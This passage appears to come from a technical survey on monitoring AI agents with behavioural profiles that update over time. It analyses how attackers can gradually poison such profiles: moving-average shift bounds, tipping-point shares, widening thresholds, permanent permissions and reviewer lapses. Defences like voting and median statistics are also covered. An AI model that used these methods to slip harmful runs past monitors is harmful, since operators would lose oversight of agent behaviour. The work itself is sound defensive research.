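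The threshold needs updating along with the profile. Abbasi and colleagues trained detectors on agents from several fields, such as email and banking, and tested them on a field where every tool was new. The thresholds set on the training data no longer worked, even for a detector that reads tool names as text and so can represent unfamiliar ones.

Training can prepare a detector for new tools in advance. Another detector by Abbasi and colleagues used a single input to represent any unknown tool, but that input never appeared in training, so new tools led to arbitrary scores. When they replaced a random 20% of tool names with this input during training, the detector no longer lost its lead over a rival as unfamiliar tools became more common. The comparison measured how well the detectors rank runs, so it doesn't show that this training would reduce false alarms.

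### An early comparison on computer users

Lane and Brodley (1998) tried several of these methods on human users in *Approaches to Online Learning and Concept Drift for User Identification*. Their description of the problem still applies: the monitor has to follow a user's changing habits without adapting to hostile actions, and it gets no feedback when it makes a mistake.

Lane and Brodley used UNIX commands that eight people had typed over more than a year. The profile stored sequences of ten tokens (command names and options), and the monitor flagged activity whose similarity to the profile fell outside a permitted range. The monitor started with 1,000 tokens that they assumed to be clean and a range that would flag 2% of them. To imitate an intruder, they added 1,000 tokens from another user to the end of each record.

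The table gives the results for one user after 15,000 tokens. All three methods stored every sequence the monitor had classed as normal and differed only in how they set the permitted range.

| How the method sets the range | User's own activity accepted | User 2 detected | User 4 detected | User 6 detected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| From the whole profile | 80.9% | 6.9% | 55.1% | 21.5% |
| From the latest 1,000 tokens | 51.3% | 96.3% | 79.4% | 97.7% |
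| Shifted in line with the recent trend | 84.2% | 17.0% | 66.8% | 95.3% |

With the whole profile, the range grew so wide that the monitor missed most intruders. With a window, the range became so narrow that the monitor flagged nearly half of the user's own activity. The third method fitted a line to the latest 1,000 similarity values and moved both ends of the range by the line's slope, which kept the width constant. Across all users, this method matched or beat the whole-profile method in about 70% of tests, on acceptance and on detection. The window method beat the line-fitting method on detection in 68% of cases but lost to it on acceptance in 81%.

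Lane and Brodley also tried storing only some of the accepted sequences, which sometimes worked worse than not updating the profile at all. For user 5, a frozen profile accepted 80.8% of the user's activity after 15,000 tokens, while two selective methods accepted 57.9% and 62.9%. The selective methods never stored sequences the monitor had flagged, so they missed new habits entirely, and the permitted range narrowed around the old ones. The invoice monitor would have the same problem with the converter.

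The result was the opposite for user 2. One selective method accepted more of the user's own activity than the frozen profile did (96.5% compared with 82.9%), but it detected far fewer of user 4's commands (26.2% compared with 96.1%).

Lane and Brodley chose these users to show extreme and typical cases because the results varied too much for averages to be meaningful. The intruders were colleagues doing their normal work, so the detection rates measure how well the monitor told people apart and are weak evidence of how well it would detect attacks.

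### A separate profile for each configuration

The operator can keep a separate profile for each combination of model, system prompt and tool list instead of updating a single profile. Each trace carries a label for its configuration, and the monitor compares it with the matching profile. Old profiles stay unchanged, so if the operator withdraws a new configuration and returns to the previous one, its profile is available immediately.

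Keeping a separate profile for each combination of model, prompt and tool list leaves less data for each profile. Three models, four prompts and five tool lists make 60 combinations. If 5,000 past runs are spread evenly over them, each profile gets about 83 runs, and a behavior that occurs in 1% of runs has a 43% chance of being absent from any given profile.

The evidence is mixed on whether every model needs its own profile. Sanna's single-model detectors did no better than chance on other models' traces. In *OpenClawBench* (2026), however, a detector trained on traces from five models reached an F1 of 0.767 on a sixth, compared with 0.793 when the training data included the sixth. The two studies' results may differ because the *OpenClawBench* detector learned from more varied data. The *OpenClawBench* test was also small, with 455 traces and about 73 anomalies, and it used controlled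 tool-calling tasks.

Splitting profiles by task may help more. *Taxi* (2026) compared how agents investigated reported security flaws in code, using a similarity score based on how often each kind of action occurred. Two different models working on the same report scored 0.58, while one model working on two different reports scored 0.29. Unrelated runs scored 0.23, so sharing a model added little. The result suggests using one profile for domestic invoices and another for foreign ones, although two security reports may differ more than two supplier invoices do. The converter's release entry already provides this division.

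### Profiles built from test runs

All of these methods learn from live runs, so the profile doesn't fit the new version until some time after its release. The operator can avoid this delay by running the new version on test tasks before release and building the profile from those runs. *Risk-based test framework for LLM features in regulated software* (2026) recommends a fixed set of tests that runs automatically whenever the model, the prompt templates or the underlying documents change. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) warns that passing results from before a modification describe a system that no longer exists, so old test runs can't replace new ones.

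Narayanan and Nagaraj (2026) develop such a procedure for banks in *Recursive Governance*. Their monitor converts the agent's written reasoning into a vector. A trace as defined here doesn't contain that reasoning, but the same steps would work for vectors made from tool calls. The baseline is the average vector over at least 500 test runs for the riskiest agents, 200 for the middle tier and 50 for the lowest. The tests must cover the agent's documented tasks, the runs must not vary too much, and people must check at least 10% of the runs.

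That check is fairly light. If 5 of 500 test runs contain bad behaviour and reviewers look at a random 50, they will miss all five about 59% of the time. Even if the test tasks match real work perfectly, 500 runs will miss much of the agent's rare behaviour.

In production, the monitor compares the baseline with the average of the latest 100 runs. To set the threshold, the operator needs to know how far apart two such averages lie when nothing has changed. An obvious method is to split the 500 test runs into halves and compare those, but this goes badly wrong. The expected distance is proportional to 1/n + 1/m for averages over n and m runs, which gives

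1/250 + 1/250 = 0.008

for the two halves and

1/500 + 1/100 = 0.012

for the comparison the monitor really makes. With vectors of 128 numbers, as in Narayanan and Nagaraj's simulation, these distances vary by only about an eighth from one sample to another. A threshold meant to flag 5% of unchanged agents therefore flags about 90% of them. Drawing random samples of 500 and 100 from the test runs, with replacement, gives the right threshold.

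With that correction, the simulated monitor accepted all 10 unchanged agents and flagged all 7 changed ones. The experiment used random vectors and no language model, and the simulated changes were large, so it tests little beyond the arithmetic.

| Method | When the profile fits the new behaviour | What it needs | What it forgets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retraining on new runs | After about 3/p runs for behaviour with frequency p | Clean runs from after the change | Everything the agent hasn't done since |
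| Sliding window | Gradually, over N runs | The latest N runs | Whatever has not occurred for N runs |
| Moving average | Half after 69 runs at a = 0.01 | Only the current average | All older behaviour, by degrees |
| Separate profiles | As for retraining, or at once if an old configuration returns | Version labels and enough runs for each configuration | Nothing |
| Test runs before release | On the day of release | A test suite, a sandbox and reviewers | Whatever nobody thought to test |

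### OpenEvoShield

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *OpenEvoShield*, combine a moving average with a second learner that works at a different speed. They reason that attackers change tactics quickly while normal work changes slowly, so a monitor should learn quickly about attacks and slowly about normal behaviour. Otherwise, it could mistake a burst of hostile activity for a new normal.

The system monitors groups of agents that exchange messages to solve a task together, some of which an attacker may control. It works in rounds, each with four steps:

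1. A controller measures how far the latest messages have drifted towards known attacks and away from the last 20 rounds of normal traffic. It then sets two learning rates, one for attacks and one for normal behaviour.
2. The boundary updater represents the round as a vector and moves the centre and spread of normal behaviour towards it, using the moving-average formula. The boundary is wide enough to include 95% of past normal rounds. A small language model also scores how normal each agent's recent messages look.
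3. Three classifiers learn from the latest attacks at the faster rate, with a penalty for overwriting what they learned about earlier ones.
4. A detector combines all the evidence and labels attacks unlike any known type as "unknown".

The listed base rates are 0.001 for attacks and 0.0001 for normal behaviour, and the controller raises them when it measures drift.

Zhang and colleagues tested the system in a simulation of 100 rounds. Nothing changed in the first 30. From round 31 to 70, a new variant of attack appeared every five rounds while normal behaviour shifted. In the last 30 rounds the attacks were of kinds absent from the training data, and normal behaviour went on shifting. They also ran versions of the system with parts missing:

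| Version | False positive rate, rounds 31–70 | False positive rate, rounds 71–100 | New kinds of attack detected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full system | 4.2% | 4.8% | 61.8% |
| No boundary updater | 11.3% | 14.5% | 53.7% |
| Equal learning rates | 7.2% | 8.5% | 55.3% |
| No rate controller | 8.5% | 9.8% | 49.2% |
| No attack-side learning | 7.8% | 10.2% | 35.8% |
| No detector for unknown attacks | 3.2% | 3.5% | 0% |

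The rates, which are for benign agents, suggest that the boundary updater prevents about two thirds of the false alarms in the last phase and that unequal learning rates prevent nearly half.

In a worked example very similar to the currency converter case, the benign agents received two new tools in round 55, at the same time as an attacker began flooding the group's shared memory with misleading text. The false positive rate stayed between 3.5% and 4.1% through round 61, but rose to 18.3% for a comparison system that used a single learning rate for everything.

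### Why the slow boundary may not explain the result

Zhang and colleagues credit the slowly moving boundary, but the listed rates are too low for that to be the explanation. In the worked case, the rate for normal behaviour peaked at 0.00038 in round 55 and then fell towards 0.0001. With one update a round, the centre moved only about 0.1% of the way to the new behaviour by round 61. Even at the peak rate throughout, it would have moved less than 0.3%. At the base rate, it would move about 1% of the way over all 100 rounds.

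The timing is just as hard to reconcile with the explanation. The false positive rate was 3.6% in round 54 and 3.9% in round 55, when the new tools first appeared. The boundary had not yet had time to adapt, so something else must have kept false alarms low from the start.

The language model that scores messages is a likely candidate. Zhang and colleagues trained it on 1,000 normal and 1,000 hostile message histories, and in this case it gave the benign agents an average normality score of 0.87 and the attacker 0.19. Its scores depend on whether an agent sticks to its task and stays consistent, which a new tool doesn't necessarily affect. The scorer and the moving boundary belong to the same module, so the version with "no boundary updater" may have lost both, and the rise to 14.5% can't be attributed to either one alone.

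The controller's 20-round window also adapts much faster than the boundary. By round 61, however, just six of its 20 rounds came from after the change, so the window could explain only part of the result.

A decisive test would switch off only the moving average and leave the scorer running. The original explanation could still hold if the software updates the boundary many times a round, or at higher rates than the paper lists.

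The 18.3% is also an imperfect comparison, because the other system used one learning rate and also lacked a controller to detect drift and a detector for unknown attacks. The version of OpenEvoShield with equal rates is a fairer test of the central idea. In that comparison, the gap in the last phase was 8.5% against 4.8%.

Several features of the experiment would not carry over to a real deployment. The attack classifiers learn from the true label of every round, which an operator seldom has, at least not promptly. The drift was simulated and came in distinct phases, and Zhang and colleagues concede that real drift may be less orderly. They leave for future work any test of attackers who know about the monitor and adapt to it. The paper gives no error bars, and its reproducibility checklist describes a different system, PropGuard.

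### Learning from people's verdicts

Labels can also come from the people who review the alarms. *Nautilus Compass* (Wang, 2026) describes a monitor for coding assistants that lose track of their user's instructions in long sessions. It compares each user prompt with example sentences, or anchors, that describe good and bad working habits, and raises an alert if the bad ones match better. Although it monitors prompts rather than tool calls, its update method would work equally well for patterns in traces.

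Users mark each alert as true or false. The monitor multiplies the weights of the bad-habit anchors responsible by 0.7 for each false alert and by 1.1 for each true one, keeping each weight between 0.05 and 2. An anchor therefore loses weight over time unless at least about 79% of its alerts are true. The monitor also adds prompts that caused false alerts to its examples of good habits, and prompts that caused true alerts to its examples of bad ones.

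Such a rule depends heavily on the base rate. Snowflake's reviewers found about 27 false alarms for each confirmed detection. At that ratio, every anchor would soon fall to the minimum weight, including those that had produced true alerts, because nine false alerts with no true ones in between are enough to reduce it that far.

Before the monitor adopts an update, it scores a fixed set of 100 prompts, half good and half bad, with both the old and new versions. It accepts the new version only if the AUROC rises by more than 0.005, rejects it if the AUROC falls by more than 0.01, and marks anything in between as marginal.

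Checking a new version before adopting it is a good idea, but this check is weak. The 100 prompts form 2,500 pairs of one good and one bad prompt, so an improvement of 0.005 means the new version orders 13 more pairs correctly. Wang had also reworded some of the prompts that the monitor got wrong and added them to the anchors, so the set is no longer an independent test.

The rule also works poorly for legitimate changes. If the operator of the invoice agent updates the monitor to account for the converter, a test set from before the release would show no improvement, even if the update is good, because it contains no conversions. A better check would require the monitor to still catch the old attacks and to pass both the old and new benign runs.

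The monitor has users label alerts close to the threshold first. Wang estimates from theory that this could cut the labeling work tenfold, but has not measured how many alerts users are willing to label.

### When a profile should expire

An operator also needs a rule for when to stop trusting a profile. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (Hsu, Bankhwal and colleagues, 2026) proposes one for a related document, also called a "profile". This is a signed statement of what an agent may do, how much independence it has and which controls contain it, along with the evidence for these claims. It goes out of date for the same reasons as a behavioural profile.

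Each statement has an end date and a list of changes that cancel it early. The list typically includes a new field of work, a more consequential type of action, the loss of an important control, and any change to the model or surrounding software that could alter the behaviour under test. In both worked examples, one for a coding agent and one for an agent that reviews alerts about financial crime, the statement lasts one month or until a material change, whichever comes first. If many agents share a platform, a material change to the platform cancels all their statements.

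Narayanan and Nagaraj are stricter. When the provider releases a new version of the model, they suspend the agent, discard the baseline and start again with new test runs, with no exceptions for the two riskier tiers. The monitor also compares a fingerprint of the system prompt with the registered one at every run. If they differ, it suspends the agent until somebody has reviewed the change.

How practical such rules are depends on how long a rebuild takes. If changes arrive at random at a rate of λ a day, and each one restarts a rebuild that takes r days, the agent has a valid profile for a share e^(−λr) of the time:

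| Time to rebuild | Two changes a week | Twenty changes a week |
|---|---|---|
| Five days of live runs | 24% | Practically never |
| Two hours of test runs | 98% | 79% |

An operator who depends on many tool servers can therefore enforce strict expiry only by running fast automated tests or by limiting retests to what a change affects. Hsu and colleagues favour partial retesting for some changes but list the question of which ones as unresolved.

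A list of changes that cancel a statement works only if somebody notices the change. The apparent silent update to GPT-4o described earlier would not have triggered any entry on such a list. *A Diagnostic Framework and Multi-Evaluator Audit of Evaluator-Driven Preference Dynamics*, which reported that case, concludes that its measurements stayed valid for a matter of weeks. An end date limits how long a statement can stay in force after an unnoticed change, and Hsu and colleagues mention the option of cancelling every statement after a fixed number of days unless someone renews it with fresh evidence. For a behavioural profile, that evidence would usually be the agent's most recent runs, which may include behaviour that an attacker has caused in the meantime.

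## How can an attacker move a profile that keeps learning?

When a profile keeps updating, the runs that the monitor accepts today help determine what it accepts later. An attacker who can influence some of the agent's runs may be able to exploit this through gradual poisoning. The attacker causes runs that are slightly unusual but still acceptable, and these early runs need not do any harm. The profile shifts or widens to fit them, and the monitor begins to accept runs it would have flagged a month earlier.

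An attacker can't move a frozen profile this way, so the risk comes from letting the profile adapt at all. An intruder can shift the profile without planning to, by staying long enough for their activity to become part of the baseline. *From Noise to Signal* (2026) notes that statistical baselines for security logs catch abrupt deviations well but may lose sensitivity to anomalous behaviour that persists.

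### How far an attacker can pull an average

Suppose the profile is a single number c, the moving average of some feature, and the monitor accepts any run within a fixed distance r of c. Benign runs centre on 0, where c also starts. Each accepted run moves c a fraction a of the way towards that run's value. An attacker supplies a fraction v of the runs. In the worst case for the operator, all the attacker's runs lie at c + r, the edge of the accepted range, since the monitor would reject anything further out.

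Each of the attacker's runs then moves the centre outwards by ar, and each benign run moves it back by ac on average. The expected step per run is

a × [v × r − (1 − v) × c].

At the start c is 0, so nothing opposes the attacker. As c grows, the benign runs pull back harder, until the two effects cancel at

c = v × r / (1 − v).

With a 5% share the centre settles at about 0.05r, with 20% at 0.25r, and with half of all runs at r.

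In the invoice example, suppose the monitor accepts payments within 1,000 euros of a running average of 2,000, so it flags anything above 3,000. An attacker who controls 5% of the payments could raise that limit to about 3,053 euros on average, and one who controls 20% could raise it to 3,250. Neither would get a payment of 5,000 euros accepted, however long they tried.

The learning rate a doesn't appear in the result, because a slower rate weakens the attacker's runs and the benign runs equally. It only changes how long the shift takes. For an attacker with a 5% share:

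| Learning rate a | Runs to complete 95% of the shift | Time at 1,000 runs a day |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 314 | 8 hours |
| 0.001 | 3,152 | 3 days |
| 0.0001 | 31,532 | 32 days |

The delay gives the operator more time to notice, but it also prolongs the false alarms after every legitimate change. A slow average is also less likely to cross the limit by chance.

### When benign runs stop pulling back

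This calculation assumes that the monitor keeps accepting every benign run. If all benign runs lay exactly at 0, the monitor would accept them until c reached r, which would require the attacker to supply half of the runs. Beyond that point, the monitor would flag the benign runs and learn only from the attacker's, so the centre would move away without limit.

Real benign runs vary, so the tipping point comes earlier. The benign runs furthest from the attacker's side are the first to fall outside the accepted range, and they are also the ones that pulled back hardest. Suppose benign runs are spread evenly between −r and r. With the centre at c, the monitor flags a share c/2r of them, and the rest have an average of c/2. The attacker's push and the remaining benign pull are then, apart from the factor a,

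v × r and (1 − v) × (1 − c/2r) × c/2.

The pull is strongest at c = r, where it equals (1 − v) × r/4. If an attacker controls more than 20% of the runs, their push exceeds this maximum and the centre never settles. The same calculation for a bell curve, with r equal to three standard deviations, gives a threshold of about 33%.

| Benign runs | Centre settles at, with a 5% share | With a 20% share | Tipping point |
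|---|---|---|---|
| All identical | 0.05r | 0.25r | 50% |
| Bell curve, r at three standard deviations | 0.05r | 0.27r | 33% |
| Spread evenly across the accepted range | 0.11r | r | 20% |

An operator would have a good chance of noticing a runaway profile, because false alarms rise steeply as the profile approaches the tipping point. With evenly spread runs, the monitor flags half of all benign runs by that point. A smaller shift can add very few false alarms. In the bell-curve case, an attacker with a 5% share raises the false positive rate only from 0.27% to 0.31%.

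Rising false alarms are also ambiguous, since they are the usual sign of legitimate drift. An operator who blames a recent release may respond by updating the profile faster, which would help the attacker.

### Kloft and Laskov's analysis

Kloft and Laskov derived this limit for profiles with any number of features in *Online Anomaly Detection under Adversarial Impact* (2010), and published a fuller analysis in *Security Analysis of Online Centroid Anomaly Detection* (2012). Their detector stores the average of past data, called the centroid, and flags any data point more than a fixed radius from it. They measure the attacker's progress along the line from the original centroid to the behaviour the attacker wants accepted, which reduces the problem to one dimension.

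Several assumptions make the mathematics tractable:

- The profile starts from clean data, and its radius never changes.
- Benign data keep the same average throughout.
- The attacker knows the detector and its training data, and can add data but not alter what is already there.

The last assumption probably overestimates what an outsider attacking an AI agent can see, since they would rarely have access to the agent's traces. Kloft and Laskov make it deliberately, because security shouldn't depend on secrecy. The assumption about benign data is less cautious. If legitimate work drifts in the direction the attacker wants, the two shifts add up, and the formula covers only the attacker's part.

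They first considered an attacker who supplies every update. If the detector uses all past data, adding i attack points to n original ones moves the centroid by at most ln(1 + i/n) radii, a result they credit to Nelson and Joseph. With a moving average whose learning rate is 1/n, the shift is i/n radii. For n = 5,000, moving the centroid by three radii takes 15,000 attack points with the moving average and at least 95,000 when the detector uses all past data. But a profile that uses all past data also becomes very slow to adapt to legitimate changes.

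Kloft and Laskov also examined detectors that keep a fixed number of data points and discard one for each new arrival. Discarding the oldest point or a random one gave no better protection. The shift still grew in proportion to the number of attack points when the detector discarded the point most similar to the new one, although they had expected more from this rule, which preserves variety.

The picture improves when the attacker supplies only a share v of the data. The expected shift after i data points is then

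(1 − (1 − (1 − v)/n)^i) × v / (1 − v)

radii. The first factor approaches 1 over time, which leaves the limit derived above. Kloft and Laskov consider this a much stronger guarantee than the one for unlimited memory, because an attack beyond the limit fails even with infinite effort.

They then allowed the detector to reject benign data, as in the tipping-point calculation. If the operator restores a safe profile whenever the false positive rate exceeds α, the expected shift stays below

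(v + α × (1 − v)) / ((1 − v) × (1 − α))

radii. For a 5% share and α = 0.5%, that is 0.058 radii instead of 0.053. The proof requires benign data to be symmetrical about the centre along the attacker's line, which is unlikely for something like payment amounts, where a few are very large.

### How much traffic the attacks needed

Kloft and Laskov tested the theory on 2,950 ordinary requests to a research institute's web server and 20 kinds of attack from a toolkit for security testing. They set the radius so that the detector flagged 0.1% of ordinary requests. The attacks lay between 0.058 and 0.179 radii outside the boundary. According to the formula, an attacker would need to control between 5.5% and 15.2% of the traffic to make the detector accept them.

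Simulations of the two extremes closely matched the predictions, although they used the same fixed mixture of benign and hostile data as the theory. For the most distant attack, with a predicted share of 15.2%, poisoning failed at 14% and succeeded at 16%. For the nearest, with a predicted share of 5.5%, it failed at 4.5% and succeeded at 6%.

The required shares were low because the attacks already looked much like ordinary requests. If an attack lies d radii outside the boundary, the attacker needs a share of at least

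v = d / (1 + d).

An attacker must control just under 5% of the data to make the profile accept a run 0.05 radii outside its boundary, and half of the data if the run is a full radius outside. Features that clearly separate harmful runs from benign ones therefore protect an updating profile far more than a slow learning rate does. No comparable measurements exist for agents, so we don't know whether a typical hijacked run lies 0.05 radii outside the boundary or 5 radii.

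### What determines the attacker's share

The share v refers to the updates of one profile, which can be very different from the attacker's share of the company's traffic. Suppose an attacker controls a supplier that sends 50 of the invoice agent's 1,000 invoices a day, all of them in a foreign currency. The operator's choice of profile then matters a great deal:

| Profile | Attacker's share of updates | Limit if all benign runs are accepted |
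|---|---|---|
| Pooled across ten agents with 1,000 runs each | 0.5% | 0.005r |
| One for the invoice agent | 5% | 0.05r |
| One for the 120 invoices a day that need conversion | 42% | 0.71r |

A 42% share exceeds the threshold for a bell curve, so an attacker might be able to move the third profile without limit. Separate profiles may reduce false alarms, but each has fewer benign runs to counteract the attacker's.

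A profile pooled across ten different agents needs a larger radius, so more harmful behaviour fits inside it even without poisoning. Pooling also fails to dilute the attacker's influence if the attacker controls something all ten agents use, such as a tool server, because the attacker can then influence the same share of every agent's runs.

If the profile updates after every tool call rather than every run, an attacker can also gain influence by making runs longer. Suppose the attacker controls 50 of 1,000 runs and makes 40 calls in each, while the other 950 runs have four calls each. The attacker's 5% of runs would then supply 34% of the updates, provided the monitor didn't flag them for their length.

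Data on real deployments are scarce. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) says that current frameworks for deploying agents don't meet the basic requirement of maintaining behavioural baselines across sessions. Operators without such a baseline can't measure who contributes to one.

### Thresholds that widen

Kloft and Laskov kept the radius fixed partly because updating it would give attackers a second parameter to poison. Many practical monitors do update it. OpenEvoShield, for instance, adjusts both the centre and the spread of normal behaviour.

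A common rule sets r at three standard deviations of the accepted runs. Suppose the attacker's runs lie at both edges of the accepted range in equal numbers, so the centre stays where it is. If benign runs have a standard deviation of σ, and the monitor keeps recalculating the threshold, it settles where

r² = 9 × [(1 − v) × σ² + v × r²],

which gives

r = 3σ × √((1 − v) / (1 − 9v)).

This formula ignores the few benign runs that fall outside the range. A 1% share of the runs widens the envelope by about 4%, a 5% share widens it by 31%, and a 10% share triples it. At one ninth (about 11%), the formula no longer has a solution and the envelope grows without limit. With a fixed radius, a 5% share extended the envelope by only 5%, on one side.

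Rules based on the largest accepted value are weaker still. Dang's Praetor allows 5% slack around the numerical values it has learned. If an operator relearned such a limit every week from the accepted runs, and one run a week came close to the limit, the limit would double in about 15 weeks. The attacker's share of the runs hardly matters here, because ordinary payments don't lower the maximum, however many there are.

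### Permissions that never expire

The limit on c exists because benign runs pull the average back. Profiles made of permitted sequences often have no such mechanism. TraceAegis, for example, never removes a relation between tools. Liu and colleagues present this as an advantage because it lets the model of the agent's behaviour grow consistently, but it also makes any relation added by mistake permanent.

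TraceAegis bases a tool's level on its earliest position in any past trace. If the operator of the invoice agent admitted one trace that began with schedule_payment, that tool would move to the top level, and 10,000 later traces in the proper order would not move it back. The monitor would flag such a trace at first, so somebody would have to approve it.

The content rules might be easier to move gradually, because the semantic check accepts near matches. If the operator regularly merged accepted traces into the rules, each near match could become a new condition with its own near matches. TraceAegis's instruction to discard outliers when merging would slow this down. Liu and colleagues tested a profile built from benign traces, so their results don't show how quickly an attacker could move the rules.

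A permanent permission can become dangerous even if the operator was right to approve it. Suppose the accounting software takes over the supplier check, as in the earlier example, and the operator approves the shorter sequence of calls. If the company later returns to the old version of the software, that sequence again leaves the supplier unchecked. The profile still permits it, so a hijacked agent could skip the check without raising an alarm.

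A sliding window would drop the old sequence only after it stopped occurring for long enough. Once the monitor accepts the sequence, an attacker can keep it in the window by repeating it.

### Reviewers who approve too readily

Human review can stop an attacker's runs from reaching the profile, but it has to work consistently. Suppose reviewers wrongly approve 5% of the harmful runs they see. After 20 such runs, the chance that they have admitted at least one is

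1 − 0.95²⁰,

or about 64%. If they get careless and approve 20%, it rises to about 99%. For a moving average, one bad run makes little difference. For a profile that never withdraws a permission, it may be all the attacker needs.

The risk is greatest just after a legitimate release. The currency converter produces about 120 flagged runs a day, nearly all harmless, and a reviewer will be tempted to approve them as a batch. A harmful run that also uses the converter would be easy to miss.

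Updates may also get little human attention. *Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear* (Ming, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a self-updating safety filter for language models that adapts to a new threat in 16 to 24 hours, with about two hours of human effort. The manual process it replaced took 40 to 90 hours. The filter learns about new threats rather than keeping a profile of normal behaviour, and a short review can still be careful. But the time saved shows why operators would want to automate most of the process, and an operator who updates a behavioural profile every day could hardly spend 40 hours on each update.

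### The missing test on agents

No published study appears to have tested gradual poisoning against a continually updated behavioural profile of an AI agent. Of the eleven evaluations that Abbasi and colleagues audited, only Praetor's included attackers who adapt to the monitor, but such adaptation is a different problem from changing what the monitor learns.

The closest experiments test defences that learn from attacks. In *Poisoning Self-Evolving Security Policies in LLM Agents*, Noor and Jiang (2026) found that a single bad episode cut an agent's success on legitimate tasks from 50 out of 50 to 18, but they failed to weaken the defence's protection. In *Membrane*, Choi, Yang and colleagues (2026) report that poisoning their self-updating filter changed the success rate of attacks by less than one percentage point. Noor and Jiang add that the filter's wrongful refusals rose from 10.8%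 to 15.4% when 20% of its memory was poisoned.

These results are reassuring about those defences, which learn from harmful examples and so mainly become too strict when their data is poisoned. The results provide little evidence about anomaly-based monitors, which learn from accepted behaviour. Poisoned data expands what such a monitor permits, so it would be more likely to let attacks through.

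Evidence from other fields may not transfer either. In *Empirical Analysis of Evasion and Poisoning Against Malware Data Drift Detection*, Yang, Lie and Papernot (2026) found that attacks on malware drift detectors behave differently from attacks on malware classifiers, and that adding more poisoned samples can make them less successful. Kloft and Laskov's formula is therefore the best available guide to a monitor that keeps a moving average and a fixed radius, but it has not been tested on agents and doesn't apply to profiles built from rules or permitted sequences.

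## Which safeguards limit how far an updating profile can be moved?

In Kloft and Laskov's formula, the limit on the shift is proportional to the attacker's share of the runs. An operator can reduce that share by keeping suspicious runs out of the profile, or choose statistics that give each run less influence. The operator can also limit the profile's total movement, whoever causes it. Each safeguard also slows the profile's response to legitimate changes, which adds false alarms, staff work or both.

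### Reviewed runs and controlled tests

The most direct safeguard is to let the profile learn only from runs that a person has checked. At two minutes a run, checking all 1,000 of the invoice agent's daily runs would take about 33 hours, the work of more than four people. Checking a random 50 each day would take under two hours, but collecting 5,000 reviewed runs would then take 100 days, and the agent will probably have changed by then.

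Even a perfect reviewer would miss some poisoning. A reviewer would be right to approve a payment of 2,950 euros to a real supplier for real goods, but the payment still raises the average. Reviewers therefore also need to see how a proposed update would change the profile, for instance which known attacks the updated profile would start to accept.

Controlled tests reduce this problem because the operator writes the inputs. The workflow in *Test Before You Deploy* starts with a written statement of which failures are unacceptable in each use. The operator groups the tests by risk, runs each one several times and compares the results with agreed limits. If the results exceed a limit, the operator revises the prompt or workflow, or switches to a fallback, and tests again. The workflow is intended for judging model updates, but traces from passing tests could also train a behavioural profile.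 An attacker could then influence the profile only through something the tests share with live operation, such as a tool server. However, the monitor would raise a false alarm whenever the agent did something legitimate that nobody had thought to test.

### Holding new runs back

The operator can also store new runs for, say, 30 days before the profile learns from them. That gives suppliers time to complain about missing payments, and the company time to delete any run that turns out to have been hijacked. If half of the undiscovered attacks come to light every ten days, 87.5% will have come to light after 30 days.

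The converter causes about 120 false alarms a day, so a 30-day wait means about 3,600 false alarms unless the operator lets runs that match the release entry into the profile early. Waiting also doesn't limit how far the profile can move, because nobody complains about a poisoning run that did no harm, and it still enters the profile a month later.

### Voting among models from different periods

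In *Casting out Demons* (2008), Cretu, Stavrou and colleagues described a way to clean training data without labels. They assumed that any particular attack appears in only a small part of a long record. They divided the record into periods of a few hours, trained a small model on each period, and used every model to classify every item as normal or abnormal. They removed an item if the share of models that classified it as abnormal exceeded a threshold V, then trained the final profile on the rest.

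This was tested with two detectors, Anagram and Payl, on 500 hours of real network traffic from three hosts. The traffic already contained attacks on forum software.

| Detector and host | Attacks detected, uncleaned data | Attacks detected, cleaned data | False positive rate, uncleaned | False positive rate, cleaned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anagram, www1 | 0% | 100% | 0.07% | 0.10% |
| Anagram, www | 0% | 100% | 0.01% | 0.34% |
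| Anagram, lists | 0% | 100% | 0.04% | 0.10% |
| Payl, www1 | 0% | 77% | 0.84% | 6.64% |
| Payl, www | 40% | 61% | 6.02% | 10.43% |
| Payl, lists | 64% | 87% | 64.14% | 2.40% |

Anagram had learned the attacks as normal, so it caught none of them until the researchers cleaned its training data. The rates are per packet, and hostile packets were rare. On the host www, a false alarm rate of 0.34% over about 656,000 test packets produced about 2,230 false alarms. Only 70 packets were hostile, so precision was about 3%.

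Cretu and colleagues proposed handling these alarms automatically by sending flagged packets to a shadow server, a copy of the real server with extra instrumentation to detect a break-in. The slower of their two designs takes 44 times as long per request as the real server. They estimated that sending 0.1% of traffic there by mistake would raise the average delay by about 4%. An operator could similarly replay an agent's flagged runs in a sandbox. But a shadow server detects technical signs of an attack, and a payment to the wrong supplier may leave none.

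Voting fails against an attack that persists. When every period contained the same attack packet, Anagram's detection rate fell from 100% to between 29% and 38%. The false positive rate hardly changed, so an operator could not have used it to notice the problem. The test used V = 35%, which means an item stays in the training data if at least 65% of the models accept it.

Legitimate changes have to pass the same vote. Suppose the operator of the invoice agent keeps one model for each of the last 20 days and also sets V at 35%. Runs with the converter stay out of the profile until 13 of the 20 models have learned them, and by then the monitor has raised about 1,560 false alarms. After that, such runs are admitted whether a release or an attacker introduced them. Runs of the year-end procedure would never get enough votes to enter the profile.

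To counter persistent attacks, Cretu and colleagues suggested that organisations share their models of abnormal traffic, so that each can discard what another has identified as hostile. An attacker would then have to poison all of them at once. That is a reasonable obstacle to attacks on separate web servers, but a weaker one when agents all depend on one popular tool server.

A 2009 follow-up by Cretu, Stavrou and colleagues, *Adaptive Anomaly Detection via Self-Calibration and Dynamic Updating*, aimed to remove the human expert from calibration and updating. It lists exceptions and expected future changes in the system's behaviour among the things such experts may have to supply. That information would let the monitor accept the converter on the first day.

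### Medians instead of averages

*Antidote* (Rubinstein, Nelson and colleagues, 2009) aims to reduce the influence of poisoned data that gets through. The detector it studies monitored traffic on a backbone network and relearned its profile every week. It used principal component analysis, which finds the few patterns that account for most of the variation in the data, and flagged traffic that didn't fit them. An attacker could add irregular traffic along one route until the detector treated large swings there as normal. The detector might then miss a later attempt to flood a target through that route.

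The replacement, ANTIDOTE, looks for the same kind of patterns but measures variation with the median absolute deviation (MAD), which is the median distance from the median. Ordinary variance squares each distance from the average, so a few extreme values can dominate it. ANTIDOTE also uses median-based statistics to set the centre and the alarm threshold.

The researchers tested both detectors on 2004 traffic from Abilene, an American research network. Without poisoning, the original detector missed 3.67% of simulated attacks. After an attacker had raised traffic on the affected links by an average of 10%, the original missed 28%. ANTIDOTE missed about half as many attacks for the same amount of added traffic, and performed almost as well as the original when there was no poisoning.

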